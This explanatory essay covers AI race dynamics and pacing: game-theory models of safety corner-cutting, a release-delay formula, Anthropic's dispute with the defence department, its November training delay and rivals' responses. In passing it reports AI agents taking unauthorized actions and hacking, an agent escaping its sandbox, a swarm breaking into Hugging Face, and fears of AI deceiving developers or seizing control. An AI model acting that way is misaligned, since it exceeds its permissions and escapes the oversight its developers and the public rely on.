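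Anthropic answers that it never wanted to approve operations. It excluded two broad kinds of use and left every other decision to the military. But Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If that is right, a general restriction could still have let the company veto an operation in an emergency.

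Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for work it thinks unsafe. The company knows how Claude fails, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A supplier that declines a sale isn't deciding what the military may do, as long as the military can buy elsewhere.

The government's best reply is to the claim that the law is out of date. The government can say that if Congress has failed to regulate a new kind of surveillance, Anthropic can ask it to pass a law, as anyone else can, but shouldn't impose the missing rules through a sales contract. Anthropic can answer that Congress may take years, and that it doesn't have to take part in the surveillance in the meantime.

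Anthropic's case is strongest on weapons, because its engineers are well placed to judge whether Claude can do the job. On surveillance, the public has a better claim than any company to decide what the state may do to its citizens. Even so, the department's argument is a much better reason to choose another supplier than to punish Anthropic.

### What the refusal protected

Anthropic kept its two bans at considerable cost. It told the court that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A smaller company that depended on defence work would probably have accepted the government's terms.

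The bans do little to restrain the department once it uses other companies' models. Americans then have to rely on those companies' contracts and on the law. Anthropic's refusal may still have helped indirectly by drawing attention to what its competitors were signing. OpenAI published its red lines within a day of reaching its deal and strengthened the surveillance terms two days later, after its first statement failed to calm critics.

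Public attention is an unreliable safeguard because most government contracts don't become front-page news and classified ones may never become public. Congress could set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that apply to the department whichever model it uses. A supplier would then no longer risk losing the contract to a competitor with looser rules, and the limits would come from the elected officials who the department says should set them.

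## Competition, delay and the cost of each

A company with looser rules can win a government contract, and a company that tests less can reach customers first. Managers who know this may approve a launch sooner than they would without competitors. In a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the whole industry.

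### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

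The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. It succeeds in only 90% of those wins, but its expected payoff still rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and if both choose 0.9, each again has an even chance of winning but an expected payoff of only 0.45.

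Each team can gain by undercutting the other again, until both reach 0.5. A team that then went down to 0.4 would win more often but expect only 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and each team expects half what it would have if both had stayed safe.

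The same reasoning gives a general formula. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. With n teams, each team wins one race in n, and the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in each of those wins, so the team loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

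The table applies the formula with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

More rivals make this race more dangerous because a team that seldom wins has less to lose by skipping precautions. Lower enmity between teams makes it safer. A higher μ also makes it safer, because precautions then reduce a team's chance of winning by less.

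Information about the teams' abilities can also make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own ability or both teams' abilities. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has more reason to skimp on safety than one who doesn't.

Real AI companies sell one model after another, several can profit at once, and none can directly set its risk of disaster, so the 50% is not a forecast. But the example shows how two teams can end up without full safety even though both would be better off with it and neither has made a mistake.

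### Rivals who can watch each other

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race in which two profit-seeking companies can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading company gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

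If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader goes only a limited distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or the other company catches up. If the risk is moderate, the companies may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.

This result is more hopeful, because the companies in the model sometimes slow down without a law. But since they care only about their own profits, they may keep racing at a level of risk that the public, which has much more to lose, would reject.

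Pacing is also harder when a company can hide its progress, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. This is a practical problem, since Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have internal models far stronger than their public ones.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) looks at companies that can stop racing but not start again. If each takes a long time to find out that the other has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs. The same happens if neither trusts the other to be rational. Faster detection usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can lead each company to wait for the other to stop first.

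These results don't really contradict the 2013 finding about information. Learning that a rival is close behind tempts a team to cut corners, while seeing a rival slow down makes it safer for the team to slow down too. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the second kind of information, which is more useful. In his September essay on pacing, Amodei called them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

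*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar pressures among people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but the player built up a private risk of as much as 10%, 60% or 90%. The results suggest that unsafe choices can come from early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. A game can't reproduce the stakes at an AI company, where unsafe development would put the public at risk as well as the managers who chose it.

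### What companies say about their competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

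Anthropic adopted a similar clause in October 2024. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another company had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Both clauses make sense for a single decision. If criminals can already get help with an attack from one model, a second model of the same ability adds less danger than the first did. But this reasoning causes trouble when every company follows it. Suppose one developer's filters stop half of all attacks and its competitors' stop 95%. A competitor could drop to 60% and still have stronger safeguards than the first developer. OpenAI's other conditions might prevent so large a cut, but OpenAI itself would judge whether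 they did.

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models, but the new version no longer promised to pause on its own. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic still planned to delay dangerous work if it had a significant lead, which resembles the leader's pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

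Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing increases risks for the racer too, that people may overestimate its benefits, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. They dispute the view, common among people who favour racing towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities), that the competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, a company that speeds up "because of competitors" is partly responsible for how fast those competitors go.

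Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. But he thinks a leading company can also start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. According to Amodei, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

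Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but objects to Anthropic racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top. He argues that this draws others into both races, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". The example of embedded evaluators partly supports both Amodei and Mowshowitz, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise almost immediately but then gave its evaluators much less access.

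At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate, but that there is no one in Europe to ask for an equivalent.

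### How long should a company wait?

A company might release a model too early even without a rival, because other people would bear most of the harm. A simple formula, applied below to hypothetical numbers, shows how much this could matter.

Suppose each day of waiting costs society b in lost benefits, so that a delay of t days costs bt. If the company released the model today, it would cause a loss of L with probability p, giving an expected harm of pL. Testing and repairs reduce this harm to pLe^(−kt) after t days, where k is the speed at which the work reduces the danger. The total cost of waiting t days is therefore:

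bt + pLe^(−kt)

Another day is worth waiting as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. On day t, further work prevents harm at a rate of kpLe^(−kt) per day. Setting this equal to b gives the best delay:

t = (1/k) ln(kpL/b)

Suppose b is 1, so society loses one unit from each day's delay, and let p be 0.05, L be 10,000 and k be 0.05. The expected harm starts at 500 units and halves about every two weeks. The first day of waiting prevents about 24 units of harm, far more than the one unit lost to delay. By day 64, another day prevents only about one unit of harm, which equals the loss from delay, so the company should release the model.

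Suppose the company bears only a tenth of the harm but the full cost of delay. It then replaces L with 1,000 in its calculation and prefers to wait about 18 days. If each day of delay also costs the company two units, perhaps because customers are leaving for a competitor, it prefers to wait about 4 days. The table shows what society loses in each case.

| Basis for the decision | Delay | Lost benefits | Expected harm left | Total cost to society |
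|---|---|---|---|---|
| All costs to society | 64 days | 64 | 20 | 84 |
| The company bears a tenth of the harm | 18 days | 18 | 200 | 218 |
| Each day also costs the company double | 4 days | 4 | 400 | 404 |
| No delay | 0 days | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The delay also depends on beliefs about the danger. Someone who thought the harm ten times as likely would wait 46 days longer, or about 110 in all. Someone who thought it a tenth as likely would wait 18 days, as long as the company that ignores nine tenths of the harm. An outsider who sees only an 18-day delay therefore can't tell whether the company is selfish or sincerely less worried.

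The quality of the testing matters as well. If k were 0.01, the work would reduce the danger more slowly and the best delay would be 161 days. At k = 0.001, a day's work would prevent only half a unit of harm, so the best delay under the formula would be zero. That result is not enough to justify release, because the expected harm would still be 500. The company should then look for better tests or consider whether to release the model at all.

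The formula treats harm as something that benefits can offset. This works for a broken product but not for a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, after which nobody could correct the mistake. A cautious person would want an extra margin for such harms, or a limit on risk that no benefit can override.

The formula also leaves out how rivals respond. If a competitor releases a similar model on day 20, customers get many of the benefits anyway, but criminals also get many of the dangerous abilities. Society then misses fewer benefits if the company keeps waiting, but the wait also prevents less harm and may cost the company more. A rival might instead slow down too, in which case one company's delay improves safety more than the formula estimates.

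Finally, a company has options besides waiting or releasing to everyone. For example, it can give defenders early access, which reduces what society loses during a long delay. It may also learn things from users that testing could not reveal.

### The case for speed

Amodei wants to slow down, but he has also made a personal argument against delay. He wrote in September that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI is going to produce such cures, a six-week delay could mean six more weeks of deaths. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths.

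How much a delayed model release slows medical progress depends on what is limiting that progress. A new drug still needs trials in people, and a stronger model can't make a patient respond to treatment sooner. If trials are the bottleneck, six weeks without a new model may postpone a cure by less than six weeks. But if researchers still lack the idea for the cure, the delay could postpone it by the full six weeks.

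In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that AI is already speeding up science, enabling new businesses and helping to defend against cyberattacks. They consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Project Glasswing's results support the point about defence. Without such a model, a defender might leave a flaw open until an attacker found it.

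Many people also fear losing to rivals abroad. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy American lead would give the country room to be careful. But a lead helps safety only if somebody eventually uses it to slow down.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect companies that are already large. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch. A company can have a commercial reason for slowing down and still be right to do so. But rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow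 would make it harder for smaller companies to compete.

### The case for delay

Amodei says that slowing AI made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any serious way. He writes that studying them to learn how to control later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

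Amodei gives two reasons for acting now: AI's growing role in its own development and the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in caused little damage, but he worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his judgement, but if he is even roughly right, a company that waits for a worse incident before slowing down may be too late.

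Others think a year or two is not nearly enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The group favors pausing research on stronger AI as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the group would favor resuming research as slowly as competition with China allowed.

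The disagreement is largely about how fast safety research can work (k in the formula). Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Lifland doubts that anyone will know with confidence how to align a superintelligent system within a year or two. If he is right, developers can use a delay of a few weeks to fix some filters and security faults, but most of the largest danger will remain.

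### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic had already slowed down once in 2026. It paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security goals before returning to its previous work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

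On November 30, Amodei published his second essay on pacing. Besides proposing a federal law, he described three measures that Anthropic was taking alone.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | How long | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Other research |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Sales of existing models |
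| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research on stronger ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | The same research with older models |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

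The training delay and the release pause concern different models, though some news reports merged them. Anthropic has not yet pretrained the model it delayed until January. The release pause affects models that are closer to sale, and Amodei said it had pushed back some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

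The release pause comes closest to the rule in the timing formula, because it should end when the filters are good enough, not on a fixed date. Outsiders could judge more easily whether they are if Anthropic published its standard, such as the share of attacks the filters must stop. Without a published standard, a company under pressure from competitors could decide that any improvement was enough.

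According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers could matter more than the dates, because six weeks help very little if the same overworked staff spend them on the same problems.

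This fits awkwardly with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had argued against stopping alone. Anthropic could answer that six weeks is a delay, not a halt, and that it still expects to influence its competitors. But the company has now slowed down twice in a year without losing its place at the front. That weakens the claim that a careful company will fall behind if it waits, at least for delays this short.

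### How much time the measures buy

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

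The two figures measure different things. Anthropic will start one training run six weeks late, but its researchers can use that time to improve their methods and existing models. Once the run begins, it may make up much of the lost time. Competitors will also keep working during the delay.

The same group expects more from waiting periods before a company uses a new model for AI research. The table gives its median estimates of how much later two milestones would arrive if the leading companies observed these periods throughout the coming acceleration.

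| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as at Anthropic | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the new one. Neither wait would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

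These estimates are highly uncertain, since nobody has yet automated AI research and the forecasters had to assume how that would happen. They also measure only how much later dangerous abilities arrive. If Anthropic's staff spend the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days. The release pause could protect the public sooner than either of the other measures, because it keeps new abilities from customers until better filters are ready.

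### Should one company stop alone?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Waiting 14 days each time would then delay that point by 84 days in total. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

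Häggström's estimate is simpler than the AI Futures Project's, and he considers it optimistic. Amodei supports a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt it alone. Häggström's main objection is moral. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

He therefore supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to defend it.

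Häggström's principle is persuasive if a company's decision to stop would delay the disaster. If Anthropic's US competitors are only a few months behind, stopping alone would directly delay the most advanced models by a few months at most, because another company would take the lead. So the argument depends heavily on the second half of SURA. If a leading company gave up its business out of fear, governments might be shocked into acting, or they might conclude that the remaining companies were more sensible. Nobody can find out which without trying, and Anthropic could not easily regain its position afterwards.

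As a compromise, Anthropic could adopt the 60-day wait for a limited period and invite competitors to match it. It would then risk a small part of its lead instead of all of it. If no competitor followed, it could return to 14 days, though critics would then have good reason to call its commitment conditional.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI's public position has moved towards Anthropic's. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option of a slowdown or temporary pause. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, Altman was telling employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026).

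In their November 30 essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

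OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it may still measure progress after models have scored 100% on ordinary tests. But it doesn't directly measure whether a model can hack a bank or deceive its developers. Companies would also have to use the same text and keep it out of their models' training data.

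Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Those are the hardest parts of any agreement between rivals. Until companies settle them, each can support limits in principle while continuing to build.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its sandbox, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". It was responding to an incident, whereas Anthropic says its November delay was a precaution. OpenAI's essay proposes shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, the problem Armstrong and colleagues described in 2013.

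### What investors made of it

Anthropic's delay was also its first big decision of this kind as a listed company. It had gone public on November 19 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened on November 30, although shareholders might have been expected to dislike the news. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the shares reached $98.85 in early trading, up about 8%, after falling below their $83 offer price the week before.

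Investors may have thought that a safer company would face fewer lawsuits and bans, or that six weeks would cost it little. Some may instead have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's trading can't separate these explanations, and the shares had already been moving sharply.

The rise suggests that investors won't automatically punish a company for a short delay. They might react differently if Anthropic extended the delay beyond January while OpenAI released a stronger model. Each day of delay would then hurt the company more, the same change that cut its preferred delay from 18 days to 4 in the timing example.
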